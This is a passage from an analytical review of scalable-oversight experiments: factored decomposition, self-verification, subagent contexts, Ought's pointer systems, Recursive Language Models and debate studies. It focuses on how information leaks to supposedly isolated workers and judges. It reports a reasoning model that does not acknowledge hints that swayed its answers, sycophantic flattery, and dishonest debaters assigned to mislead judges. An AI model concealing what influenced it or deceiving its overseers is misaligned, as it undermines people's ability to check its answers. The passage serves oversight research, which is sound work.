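Factored decomposition was 3.8 points less accurate than decomposition in one context. The loss appeared on all four datasets, from 2.0 points on TruthfulQA to 5.0 on StrategyQA. On average, factored decomposition still beat a model that had seen worked examples but wrote no reasoning (81.8% against 79.7%). It did worse than that model on OpenBookQA, which contains simple science questions (85.7% against 88.0%).

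Some of the loss came from subquestions that made no sense on their own. Radhakrishnan and colleagues saw the decomposer write such questions, get no useful answer, and ask them again without fixing them. A worker in the shared context could have checked the earlier text to see who "the father" in a subquestion was. Better decomposers might reduce this loss, partly by putting more background into each subquestion, but that background can include what the experimenter meant to hide.

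### Does the visible reasoning carry the conclusion?

Andreas Stuhlmüller, a co-founder of Ought, had another reason for isolating steps. If the steps don't share the larger context, whatever leads to the conclusion has to appear in the subquestions and answers. A person who checks them can be fairly confident of having seen all the important reasoning.

The results support this only in part. The team cut the reasoning short at different points and checked whether the model still gave the answer it had reached with the full reasoning. The sensitivity score in the table is roughly the percentage of answers that changed, averaged over those points. It rose from 11.7 to 20.5 with isolation, so the written steps mattered more, but about four in five answers stayed the same on average. The recomposer could see the root question and the options, and the same model could answer most of these questions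 correctly with no written reasoning.

Isolation had a different effect in the test with inserted mistakes. The mistakes changed 9.6% of answers with chain of thought, 28.7% with decomposition in one context, and 33.6% with isolation (factored decomposition). About four fifths of the total increase therefore came with the question-and-answer format, without hiding anything. Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that more than two thirds of the altered samples contained an error that should almost certainly have changed the answer. If that share also holds for the factored samples, the recomposer changed its answer in at most half of the cases where it should have.

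A difference in the prompts also confounds the comparison. The recomposer's prompt described the subquestions and answers as accurate and told the model to "defer to them on all matters", while the prompt for decomposition in one context had no such instruction. Some of the extra sensitivity to cuts and mistakes, and some of the resistance to wrong suggestions, may therefore come from that instruction. Running decomposition in one context with the same instruction would show how much.

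Stuhlmüller's argument also depends on how much each worker has to do. In one of the worked examples, the root question was "Was Michael Jackson born in the United States?" and the only subquestion was identical. The worker's "Yes" contains the conclusion but doesn't show the reader how the worker reached it. Isolation makes a conclusion checkable only if the subquestions are smaller than the root question.

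Hiding facts from the recomposer as well would make it harder for the recomposer to bypass the workers. For the question about the two bands, the recomposer could see "X formed in 1996 and Y formed in 2004. Did X form first?" Without the names, it has to use the dates. This would work for comparisons and arithmetic, but it is hard to see what to hide from a recomposer that has to decide whether a film review is progressive.

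### Hiding a draft from the model that checks it

An earlier answer to the root question can also bias a worker. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, using a model that checked its own drafts. In one of their examples, ChatGPT was asked for politicians born in New York, and its list included Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. When asked separately where each was born, it correctly answered Chicago for Clinton and Boston for Bloomberg.

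Their method has the model write a draft, plan questions that would check the draft's facts, answer those questions, and revise. They ran it on Llama 65B, an open model from Meta, and varied what the model could read while it answered the checking questions:

| Variant | What the model reads when it answers a checking question | Precision, Wikidata lists | Precision, Wikipedia category lists | Factual score, biographies |
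|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | (no checking) | 0.17 | 0.12 | 55.9 |
| Joint | The draft, the questions and its earlier answers | 0.29 | 0.15 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | The questions and its earlier answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | Not tested |
| Factored | One question | 0.32 | 0.22 | 63.7 |
| Factor and revise | One question, after which a separate prompt compares the answer with the draft | Not tested | Not tested | 71.4 |

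Precision is the share of listed names that are correct. The factual score is the percentage of statements in a biography that an automatic fact-checker supports. A fourth task used short questions with several answers. Its F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.39 for the draft, 0.46 for the joint variant and 0.48 for the factored one.

The factored variant beat the joint one on all four tasks. Dhuliawala and colleagues expected this, arguing that a model that can see its draft tends to repeat the draft's mistakes. Each comparison alone is weaker evidence than it appears in the table. The Wikidata test had 56 questions, and multiplying the averages by that number gives about 23 correct and 55 wrong names for the joint variant, against 21 and 38 for the two-step one. With so few names, chance could explain the 0.07 gap in precision. The main evidence for hiding the draft is that the results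 favor it each time.

The evidence for hiding the checking questions from each other is even weaker. The two-step variant did better than the factored one on the Wikidata lists and about equally well on the category lists. On Wikidata, it produced about six fewer wrong names in the whole test, so neither variant is clearly better.

Part of the improvement in precision came from dropping names. The drafts for the Wikidata questions contained about 33 correct names and about 165 wrong ones in total. The two-step variant cut the wrong names to 38, but it also cut the correct ones to 21, so a user who wanted a complete list would have been worse off.

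In the biographies, hiding the draft from the model that answers the questions raised the score by 2.9 points over the joint variant. The biggest gain, another 7.7 points, came from "factor and revise", which adds a separate step where a model sees both the draft and the answers and compares them. Trees of human workers probably need a similar step, since a parent has to see several answers at once to spot contradictions.

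### What the decomposer writes back in

Giving a worker a separate context removes only the information outside its subquestion. If the decomposer has written information meant to be hidden into the subquestion, the worker still reads it.

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested something close to this by comparing open checking questions with yes/no ones on the category lists. A yes/no question repeats the claim from the draft, while an open one leaves it out. Both kinds gave a precision of 0.15 when the model could see the draft. With the draft hidden, open questions gave 0.22 and yes/no questions 0.19. This gap is consistent with the yes/no questions bringing the draft's claims back into the fresh context. In one example, ChatGPT correctly gave John F. Kennedy Jr.'s birthplace as Washington when asked openly, but agreed when asked whether he was born in Boston.

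The evidence is thin, because a gap of 0.03 on 55 questions could easily be chance. Open questions also have another advantage, since the model can use an answer such as "Washington" to correct the draft, but not an answer of "no". Using random birthplaces in the yes/no questions would help separate the two effects.

In the experiment on factored decomposition, the decomposer was told that somebody else would answer without seeing the problem, and that it should quote passages from the question in full. This was a sensible way to get usable answers, but it could also carry a user's opinion into a supposedly clean context if the quoted passage contained one.

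Some subquestions included both the root question and an answer option, so the workers who received them knew the overall problem. One root question asked what to call it when a shoe changes form at a certain temperature. The decomposer asked about "the melting range" in one subquestion and "the visual design of the shoe" in another. It also listed three of the four options in a single subquestion and asked whether none of them fitted.

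Another decomposer, working on "When should you watch out for vampires?", first asked about vampires in folklore. Its last subquestion listed the earlier answers and repeated the root question. The worker answered "During a new moon", and the recomposer chose "in dark places". The correct option was that vampires aren't real. The decomposer had steered isolated workers away from this answer by asking about folklore first.

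A null result is hard to interpret. Suppose an experimenter gives the same subquestions to two groups of fresh workers and shows only one group the root question. If the two groups' answers match, the root question may have been irrelevant, or the subquestions may already have revealed it. The experimenter has to read the subquestions to find out which.

### Newer models and agents

Both experiments used models that are now several generations old, and no one seems to have published a repeat of either comparison with current models. The problem they addressed persists, though. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested whether DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, admits in its written reasoning that a hint influenced its answer, and found that it did in 74.8% of cases. Chen and colleagues had earlier measured 39% for the same model. The later figure may be higher because of more explicit hints,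 a more generous definition of admitting, or changes to the model. Even at the higher rate, the model didn't acknowledge the hint in about a quarter of the answers it influenced.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) is the nearest successor to the test with wrong suggestions. It lets a model call a copy of itself that hasn't read the biasing information. Both models tested mostly let the blinded copy make the final decision, which addresses the weakness of a recomposer that has read everything. To test for flattery, the study used 60 disputes, such as whether roommates should wash the dishes straight after dinner or let them soak overnight. It compared the model's support for a position when the user called it "my" opinion with its support when the user attributed it to the other person. An unbiased model would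 support the position equally in both cases.

Newer checking methods still have the checking question answered in isolation, but they let the question writer see the first answer. In *Do I Really Know?* (2026), which trains models to verify their own facts, a stronger model reads the first answer and writes a checking question, which the model in training answers without seeing that first answer. The stronger model's wording can still leak it. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026), 103 of 120 decompositions by Qwen2.5-72B passed a manual check, which is some evidence that newer decomposers are capable. But the check covered consistency with the original question and its steps, so a subquestion that gave away an answer could have passed.

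Fresh contexts are now common in AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can delegate work to subagents that each have their own context, instructions and limited set of tools. According to *SmoothAgent* (2026), a subagent's new context typically consists of its standing instructions and a message from the main agent. Like the decomposer, the main agent has read the whole task, and nothing in the design stops it from passing on more than the subagent needs.

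Agent developers usually want the main agent to pass on a lot of context. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) points out that subagents can't see the main context, so the main agent often has to repeat relevant information in its messages. *AOrchestra* (2026) compared three amounts of context on 50 questions from GAIA, a test for AI assistants. Subagents that got only an instruction lacked details from earlier steps, while those that inherited everything also got irrelevant material. Results were best when the main agent selected what to pass on. Selecting context this way is good engineering, but in an oversight experiment the selection could reveal to a worker what the main agent thinks the answer is.

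Subagents are not necessarily isolated from one another's context. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025), all agents share the same opening context, so a subagent starts with material that factored decomposition would have hidden. Experimenters who use an existing agent system need to check the text each subagent receives.

Fresh contexts may also improve workers' answers because they are shorter, rather than because they hide the root question. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which long contexts make each step less reliable. If one agent works through four equal branches of a task in a single context, the loss from context length is four times what it would be with a fresh context for each branch, ignoring any loss from passing information between contexts. A single agent that cleared its context between branches would gain just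 as much. An experimenter could separate the two effects by giving some isolated workers the root question and others an unrelated text of the same length. The likelier cause would be context length if both groups did equally badly, and the root question if only the first group's answers shifted.

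## Do pointers and shared workspaces let workers see too much?

Giving each worker a fresh context hides the rest of the problem only if the worker can't fetch it. Pointers let workers fetch text that wouldn't fit in a subquestion, and if workers can open pointers freely, they can read all of that text a little at a time.

### How a pointer works

Long answers need pointers as much as long source texts do. In a 2018 talk, Ought gave the example of a request for an essay, where the answer would be too large to send back as plain text.

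Ought's taxonomy deals with this by nesting messages inside other messages. A worker puts parts of her subquestion in square brackets, as in "What is [300] * [5019]?", and the next worker sees "What is #1 * #2?" He can pass a label on unread by asking another worker "Is #1 equal to 1?", or he can open one with a command such as "View #2", which shows him 5019.

Ought represents a book as a linked list, a chain in which each item holds a piece of text and a pointer to the next item. A worker asked to summarise a book labelled #1 opens #1 and sees "Who is John Galt?" and a new pointer, #2. Opening #2 shows the next sentence and #3, and so on.

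Here is an invented trace for a film review stored in the same way:

| What the worker does | What he sees | Sentences of the review he has read |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the task | "How does #1 describe the husband?" | 0 |
| Opens #1 | "The film begins at a wedding." (continued: #2) | 1 |
| Opens #2 | "The husband, a retired general, orders the waiters about." (continued: #3) | 2 |
| Asks another worker "What does #3 add about the husband?" | "He sulks when his wife keeps her job." | 2 |

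The worker read two sentences and got the rest from someone else's answer, which is how pointers are supposed to work. But he could have kept opening pointers until he had read the whole review, which would have taken about 50 openings for a review of 5,000 characters with 100 characters per sentence. Passing on #3 also gave the next worker access to everything from the third sentence onwards. The parent could have passed on a copy of one sentence without its continuation, but she would have needed to know which sentence mattered.

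Next-page arrows have the same effect. Ought describes a page with arrows as a combination of pointers and edits, because each click opens the next page and replaces the current one. Forbidding "View" therefore changes very little if the experimenter shows the text in an ordinary page viewer.

Opening a single pointer can sometimes reveal the source. If the text behind it is "Who is John Galt?", the first line of *Atlas Shrugged*, a worker who knows the novel learns which book he is summarising.

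### What workers learn without opening anything

A closed pointer can still reveal something about its content. In one of Ought's examples, a worker asks for ways to work out how many dimes would fill a bathtub, and the reply is "#2 is a list of 5 approaches." She knows how many approaches there are before she has read any of them. That is harmless here, but suppose a judge of the film review sees that #1 is a list of six quotes in favour of a claim and #2 is a list of one quote against it. He can guess the answer without opening either. He would learn even more from a descriptive label such as "the reviewer's complaint about the ending."

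Notes can also carry hidden content to workers who never opened the pointer. If one worker opens #3 and writes "the husband is a retired general" in the workspace, everyone who works there afterwards learns it too. When workers can only add to a workspace, the record that someone opened #3 stays visible next to the note. Ought also considered workspaces with registers, which are named slots that a new result can overwrite. In those workspaces, somebody might overwrite the record of where the note came from but leave the note itself.

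Several of Ought's other proposals similarly let workers see more. With follow-up messages, a worker who gets a question about the size of a soccer field also sees the earlier exchange about an American football field. With persistent workspaces, a parent can reword a subquestion after reading other answers, and the system sends the new wording to the worker below for another attempt. Ought also suggested giving workers a pointer to the questions above their own. In its example, a worker who wants to know which unit to use passes this pointer to a subquestion and gets back "m2". She now knows that somebody wants an area, even though she never opened the pointer. If she had opened it, she could have read the root question.

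Saved answers are harder to judge. Before the system shows a workspace to a worker, it can check whether somebody has already responded to an identical one and reuse that response. If the earlier worker left a pointer closed, Ought's design allows the system to reuse the response even when the pointer stands for something different. This works only if the response didn't depend on the hidden content. Suppose a worker remembers the film review and answers "How does #1 describe the husband?" with "As a sulking child", without opening #1. The system would then give the same answer for every other review.

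A system can reuse a saved response in many later tasks. Ought tested this in Affable, a command-line prototype. After people had worked through two short expressions in a minimal programming language, the system could evaluate all later expressions without them. That is impressive for a formal language, where the rules don't change between examples. When the tasks are in prose, reusing one contaminated response could affect many trees.

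Experimenters can use the same principle to test for leaks. They can take a response from a worker who left a pointer closed, put different text behind the pointer, and check whether the response still makes sense. "Open #1" passes this test. "As a sulking child" fails it, so the worker who wrote it must have guessed, or learned something from outside the window.

### The Mosaic experiments

Ought tried out pointers with people in Mosaic in seven one-hour sessions over two months in late 2018. Each session had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety research group) and similar organisations, who worked for about 50 hours in total across the sessions. In all but one session, they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam.

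In early internal tests, Ought asked workers not to use all their time and not to open too many pointers. It dropped these rules to make participating simpler. From then on, workers could do whatever the app allowed, and in all but the last session the main limit was time, generally 90 seconds per workspace.

A worker could read much of a passage within that 90-second limit. SAT passages at the time had roughly 500 to 750 words. Someone who reads 240 words a minute gets through 360 words in 90 seconds, or about half to three quarters of a passage, but has no time left to think or write. Few workers can have read that much in one turn, but the time limit couldn't guarantee that they saw only a small part.

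Ought later favoured a much tighter limit of about 400 characters in and 400 out, which allows around 70 words, or roughly a tenth of a passage. This limit also gives fast and slow readers the same amount of text, whereas a time limit lets fast readers see more. But the count has to include text that workers open through pointers. If it covers only the messages between workers, a worker could receive a 50-character question and then read the whole passage.

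Ought noted that short messages also make the work easier to automate later and reduce some security risks. But it suspected that the right length was a little more than the sentence or two in its own examples, and it wanted experiments with people to settle the question.

Ought drew almost no conclusions from its sessions, so dropping the rule on pointers does little to weaken them. It called the sessions exploratory and said that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". Participants finished only a few of the questions they attempted. The sessions are useful for learning how to run such experiments, but they can't show that people with small windows can answer SAT questions, because nothing limited how much each participant could see.

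### Why an oracle can tell too much

A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours in Mosaic, longer than a session. Ought saved time by having oracles answer some of the subquestions, but this put people who knew everything into a tree of workers who were supposed to know very little.

Suppose a worker asks what "it" refers to in line 12 of a passage. An ordinary worker who opens the surrounding lines might answer "the letter", while an oracle might answer "the letter, which he never sends". Nobody asked for the extra information, and it may be exactly what the parent needs for the root question. Even a careful oracle can do this, because he knows what the whole tree is for and is trying to help, and the most helpful answer often includes information that will be needed later.

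Telling oracles to answer only the question would remove the most obvious additions, but they could still choose between correct answers. "The letter", "his apology" and "the unsent page" could all be right, and an oracle who knows the root question may pick the one that points towards the answer to that question. Giving the oracle the passage but not the root question would be a better safeguard. He would take longer to see what the parent is after, although the root question of a reading test is often easy to guess from the passage and a few subquestions.

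Oracles can raise the score even when they add no extra information to their answers. In the earlier example, where workers get each of five steps right 80% of the time, the tree succeeds in 33% of cases. If an oracle answers two of the steps without error, success rises to 0.8³, or 51%. The design allows this, so it isn't a leak, but comparisons between trees with and without oracles have to correct for it. One way is to give a sample of the oracle's subquestions to ordinary workers as well. The difference in accuracy shows how much of the gain comes from the oracle making fewer errors, and the difference in wording shows how often the oracle adds extra information.

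### The relay experiment

Around the same time, Ought ran an experiment in which workers could see everything. Programmers took turns working on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. Each had ten minutes in a shared document and a code editor before handing over. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved 4.

Players were allowed to see the whole shared document, so reading it wasn't a leak. The experiment limited their time instead of their information, but this also limited how much they could learn. The document sometimes ran to ten pages, which would take about 20 minutes to read at 500 words a page and the speed assumed above. One player recalled that he sometimes spent his entire turn reading the problem and what others had tried. He made the most progress when somebody had left a clear next step that he could do without understanding the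 rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

The low success rate is weak evidence about whether such work can be split up. Ought's figures, from slightly before the final count, show 281 turns on the 40 problems. That is about seven turns, or 70 minutes, per problem, while a single player would have needed an estimated 20 to 90 minutes. Many problems didn't get enough time, and only 25 had five turns or more. Ought also noted that some participants couldn't have solved the problems alone.

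One problem went through 41 players without a solution, probably in part because of a mistake in a single line of code that every player had access to. People take in less than they can access. A worker who could have opened the whole text may have learned almost nothing from it, so experimenters need to know what each worker opened.

### Recursive Language Models

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) describe a design for language models that works much like Ought's pointers. They built it to handle texts too long for a model's context, so they had no reason to hide anything from the workers. It is a useful case because an experimenter testing factored cognition today might well start from such a system.

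The system stores the text as a variable in a Python programming environment, outside the model. The root call, which is the model that manages the task, gets the length of the text, perhaps a short excerpt from the beginning, and instructions for reaching the rest. It then writes code to search the text, print parts of it or cut it up, and the system shortens any long printout. The code can also make subcalls, each of which sends a question and some text to a model in a fresh context. In the main experiments, the root was GPT-5 and the subcalls went to the smaller GPT-5-mini. The variable isn't called a pointer, but it works as one because the root can pass the text on without reading it.

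| | Root question | Source text | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root call | Yes | Total length, length of each chunk, and whatever it prints | Any it prints |
| Subcall, as in the sample code | Usually, in full | Whatever the root sends, up to about 500,000 characters | Sometimes, as running notes |
| Subcall, in a stricter version | No | Its own part of the problem, word for word | Only those it needs |

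Shortening the printouts doesn't limit how much the root can read in total, because it can print the next piece on its next turn. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), which uses the same design, cuts printouts at about 20,000 characters. One of the texts that Zhang and colleagues describe had 76,803 characters, so a root with that limit could print all of it in four turns. A subcall could have held six copies of the same text. The standard instructions tell the root to look through the entire text before answering, which is the opposite of Ought's old rule about pointers.

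Searching a text exposes its relevant parts more efficiently than reading it page by page. In one example, the root had 1,000 documents and a long question about a town that holds a festival named after a vegetable stew. The question didn't include the name of the stew or the town. The root's first search included "dinengdeng", a Filipino stew, and "Agoo", the correct town, which it must have known or guessed from its training. The search could print up to five passages for each of nine terms, with 400 characters on either side of the term, or about 36,000 characters in total, all selected as likely to be relevant. A search that finds nothing also shows that a word doesn't occur in the text.

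Zhang and colleagues also ran the system without subcalls, which shows how far a single worker can get by opening text. On 150 questions of this kind, each with 1,000 documents, the root alone got 88.0% right, against 91.3% with subcalls, a difference of about five questions. A single model with a search tool therefore did nearly as well, but somebody who saw only the 91.3% could easily credit it to splitting up the work. Subcalls mattered more on a test where the answer depends on almost every line of the text, raising the score from 36.0% to 56.0%, although this test had only 50 questions.

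An ordinary subcall can't reach the stored text and receives only what the root sends, but in the instructions' sample code, the root sends a great deal. In one sample, the root goes through a Harry Potter book section by section to find out whether Gryffindor won the House Cup because they led. Every subcall gets the full question and the number of its section, and the last one also gets notes on what the others found. By the standards of a decomposition experiment, each of these workers has been given the root question, including the guess it contains.

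The stricter version of the same setup can hide more from subcalls. For a test made of long problems with interdependent parts, the instructions required every subcall to get a self-contained question because it "never sees the global problem". The root had to copy the question word for word, add the earlier answers it depended on, and leave out everything else. Copying word for word also protects against leaks that a decomposer might introduce by rewording the question. However, one subcall read the entire problem because its task was to plan the decomposition.

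With these instructions, the system solved 65.6% of the problems, compared with 50.6% without them and 38.7% for the underlying model (GPT-5.2) on its own. The instructions also told the root to plan first, delegate all reasoning and check every answer, and any of these may have helped, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of isolation alone. The result does show that the system can score well with the root question hidden from most workers when the problem splits cleanly.

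Other designs build the separation into the system instead of relying on instructions. In *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), a worker shares no variables with its parent and gets only what the parent passes to it. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a model that reads only the text of the current subproblem and returns only its answer. These designs prevent a worker from reading anything it wasn't given, but the parent can still pass on too much.

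### Safeguards and what they cost

The most direct safeguard is to limit the total text each worker may read, including the question, the answers and every pointer they open. The limit should be set in characters rather than in pointers opened, because one pointer may stand for a word and another for a chapter. If the workers are people, it should also apply to each person's total across workspaces, since one person may work on several nodes.

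A tight limit on how much each worker may read makes trees grow quickly. Suppose a passage has 4,000 characters and each worker may read 400, ignoring the space for the questions. Reading the passage once takes ten workers. If each replies with 100 characters, a worker above them can read only four replies, so the next level needs three workers, and the top level needs one. That makes 14 workers for a text that one person could read in about three minutes. Workers also drop detail at each level, and they may drop the sentence that settles the question.

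Neutral labels hide what a pointer stands for. Random codes are better than numbers, which reveal the order of the pieces. The experimenter can also hide how long each piece is and how many there are. But workers use this information to decide what to open. The root call in Zhang and colleagues' system gets the length of the text so that it can choose sensible pieces. A worker with twenty neutral labels may have to open ten pieces to find the right one, and so read far more than if it had been labeled "ending". Where an experiment needs descriptive labels, somebody who doesn't know the root question should write them.

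Ought's taxonomy also proposes pointers that nobody can copy, for use in conversations with the outside world. A worker who passes one on loses access to it, and sending a message uses up the pointer. Pointers to text could work the same way, so that a worker has to choose between reading a passage and delegating it. This would stop parents from reading everything first and then writing well-informed subquestions. But it would also stop them from checking an answer against the passage, which is sometimes the only way to catch a mistake.

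Finally, experimenters can log every opening, with the worker, the time and the exact text that appeared. Ought made recording the information available at each step part of its basic method. With a log, the experimenter can exclude trees in which somebody read too much, or repeat a node with a new worker who gets only the intended text. For language models, the log has to include everything the code printed, not only the passages the model retrieved by name. Logging takes little effort, but somebody has to review the records, and one of the models Zhang and colleagues tested sometimes made thousands of subcalls for a single question. Workers who know about the log may also open less than they need. And a log of openings wouldn't reveal that a worker had already read the passage at home.

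## How do experimenters make sure that people do not already know the text?

Experimenters choose a text that few people know, to reduce the risk that participants have already read it, and then hide it from the judges. In Ought's film-review experiment, for example, experts read the text and judges saw only claims and short quotes. If a judge knows nothing else about the text, any accuracy above chance must come from the arguments. The no-text baseline measures how often people are right without those arguments.

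### Ought's album reviews

In March 2019, Ought stopped asking participants to build up answers from small pieces and had them choose between finished answers instead. The texts were album reviews from Pitchfork, an online music magazine, and the root question was what the reviewer thought of the album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, so he never saw a whole review. Two experts had read the full review. One gave an honest answer, and the other tried to trick the judge with a wrong but plausible one. The experts could lie about anything except the wording and position of quotes.

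The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Each question also got one honest and one malicious answer, and a different judge chose between them under the same rules. The process ended with judges who chose without asking any questions.

Ought said it had not yet shown this to work reliably. In one extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments over more than two months, and nobody chose an answer to the root question. Ought then let the two experts agree to explore a single path through the tree and accept each other's answers everywhere else.

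Participants also developed strategies that suited Pitchfork reviews in particular. Hiding the texts doesn't prevent this, because someone who judges dozens of album reviews may get to know the genre, including how a Pitchfork writer signals disappointment, even if every review is new to him.

### The film-review experiment

For its next experiment, Ought had experts lay out the whole argument in advance. Each expert read a randomly chosen Roger Ebert review and wrote a root claim that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. Ought then showed judges three versions of the argument:

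- **Depth 0:** the root claim alone.
- **Depth 1:** the root claim with supporting and rebutting quotes.
- **Depth 2:** the root claim, subclaims, quotes for each subclaim, and rebuttals.

Depth 0 is the no-text baseline. Ought made 51 such sets and analysed the 49 in which at least four people had judged every step. Of the root claims in these sets, 24 were true and 25 were false. People made 2,722 judgments, each a probability from 0% to 100%. The depth-2 arguments averaged 4.2 steps.

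To combine the judgments on a step, Ought compared a percentile of them with a threshold. For example, if four judges say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. If the threshold is 23%, the step fails, and so does the whole argument. Ought chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data, separately for each depth, looking for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true.

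| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile and threshold | 72nd, 59% | 30th, 69% | 1st, 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

Calling every claim false would have given 51% accuracy at each depth. Judges at depth 2 got nine more claims right than that, judges at depth 1 got seven more and judges at depth 0 got two more. Since the judges at depth 0 had no evidence, their two extra correct answers probably come from fitting the settings to the data, which may have helped the other depths too. With two other settings, accuracy at depth 2 was only 59% and 55%. Ought did not claim that depth 2 was better than depth 1.

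Some of the judges' mistakes suggest that the text was hidden from them. According to one false claim, a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims mentioned the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading, and the judges didn't notice that nothing connected the two. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic take on history. Anyone who remembered the review would probably have caught the error.

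### What 20 correct guesses out of 51 can rule out

At depth 0, the median probability was 50% for both true and false claims. When participants had to choose between true and false, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly (39%). The 95% confidence interval is about 27% to 53%, so the result is consistent with guessing.

If some people know the answer and everyone else guesses, accuracy is 50% plus half the share who know. An upper limit of 53% therefore means at most about 6% knew. But the limit is this low partly because people scored below chance. If they had been right 26 times, the interval would have been 38% to 64%, and more than a quarter of them could have known the answers.

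A check with 51 guesses will often miss a moderate amount of knowledge. If participants' true accuracy were 60%, the check would show a statistically significant difference from chance only about three times in ten. Raising that to eight times in ten would take about 190 independent guesses, or about 780 if true accuracy were 55%.

The low score could also come from misleading claims. Ought's staff wrote the claims, and some true ones may have sounded implausible and some false ones plausible. Suppose 15% of participants have read a review and always answer correctly, while the rest are right only 35% of the time. Overall accuracy would be about 45%, which is too low to suggest a leak.

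A median hides a few well-informed people even more easily. Ought collected about 17 judgments per claim at depth 0. If three judges had read the review and answered with near certainty, the median would still have been 50% as long as most of the others said 50%. A better check is to look for individual judges who are often both confident and right. Ought also had judges explain each judgment in writing, so an experimenter can search the explanations for details that weren't in the window.

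The baseline covers only the root claims. The depth-2 arguments had 207 steps, 49 of them about root claims. Nobody judged the other 158, which were about subclaims, without their quotes. Knowledge of a single subclaim could have mattered a great deal, because the fitted setting for depth 2 used the 1st percentile of each argument's roughly 32 judgments, which is practically the lowest one. One judge who remembered the review and gave a false subclaim 10% could have caused the whole argument to fail, and the experimenters would have counted this as a success for splitting up the work. Having four people judge each subclaim without quotes would have taken 632 more judgments, adding about 40% to the 1,552 that Ought collected at depth 2.

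### Stories instead of reviews

People who haven't read a text may still know some of what it says, for example if it reviews a film they have seen. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* by using fiction. They took questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and kept only those about public-domain science fiction stories, which averaged 27,700 characters. Two debaters who had read the story argued, one for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, and could show the judge short quotes that the software verified as genuine. On average, the judge saw 3.5% of the story.

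Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Two or three of them usually read each story, and the others judged debates about it. Nobody judged more than one question per story, and the group discussed a story only after all its debates were over. Keeping track of who has read each story works better than asking people what they remember, although it can't reveal that somebody read the story before the experiment. To prevent a different leak, the judge saw the debaters' latest speeches only when both were ready, because the dishonest debater often took longer and the delay could have shown which one he was.

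Parrish and colleagues had earlier used the same dataset but gave judges 90 seconds with the text, and debate didn't significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues suspect that those judges learned more from skimming than from the debaters' snippets. When Michael and colleagues hid the story completely, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a "consultancy", in which they questioned a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

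Before each debate, the judge said how likely he thought each answer was. In 91% of cases, he gave both answers a probability between 45% and 55%. This baseline takes little effort to collect, and it covers exactly the people and questions in the experiment. But a person who says 50% may still have a hunch, which a forced choice would reveal.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did force people to choose. Their debaters were language models, and their judges were either models or people. In the human experiments each story appeared only once, so nobody could carry knowledge from one question to the next. Accuracy was as follows:

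| What the judge had | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| A consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

With consultancy, people scored 28 points above a coin flip but only 18 above the baseline, so more than a third of the apparent benefit disappears. Debate's gain shrinks from 38 points to 28 when measured against the baseline.

The 60% is less certain than a result from 480 judgments would usually be. It appears to come from a separate experiment in which those judgments covered only 24 questions, none of them from the main test of 47. If all the judgments were independent, the 95% interval would be 56% to 64%. But people who see the same question tend to have the same hunch. If everyone gave the same answer to a question, there would be only 24 independent observations, and the interval would be about 40% to 77%. The correct interval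 is probably wider than the first and narrower than the second.

### How people beat chance without reading the story

People can score 60% without having read the story, because the questions and answers contain clues. Suppose the question is "Why does the captain refuse to land?" and the two options are that he thinks the distress call is a trap and that he dislikes the cold. Anyone who has read some science fiction will choose the trap. If people can answer a fifth of the questions this way and guess on the rest, they will average 60%.

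Judges can also think about the person who wrote the question. Michael and colleagues told participants how the questions were created, and scored judges on finding the answer the question writer had marked as correct. They observed that debates therefore depended partly on what the writer had in mind and might have gotten wrong.

The high baseline is a little surprising, because both teams used QuALITY's hard questions. Most people who had only 45 seconds with the story got those wrong, so first impressions should be a poor guide. However, those readers chose from four options and the debates used only two, which made a correct guess more likely.

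These hunches are not leaks, since the question and the answer options are in the judge's window. But experimenters still have to subtract their effect from the score, because a supervisor checking an AI system's answer to an open research question can't rely on guessing what the question writer had in mind. To separate hunches from knowledge, an experimenter could first ask for an answer without showing the options. Someone who has read the story may write that the captain suspects a trap, which someone who is guessing will rarely do.

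Prior beliefs can also lower scores. Michael and colleagues read the cases where judges chose wrongly after hearing human experts. The dishonest expert had exploited one of the judge's false intuitions in 29% of the failed debates and 24% of the failed consultancies.

### People who know some of the answers

When questions concern real facts, some participants will already know some of the answers. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman and colleagues, 2022) found that people who could chat with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Participants' prior knowledge probably explains part of this well-known result, which looked like a sign that people could get good answers from an unreliable model by questioning it carefully.

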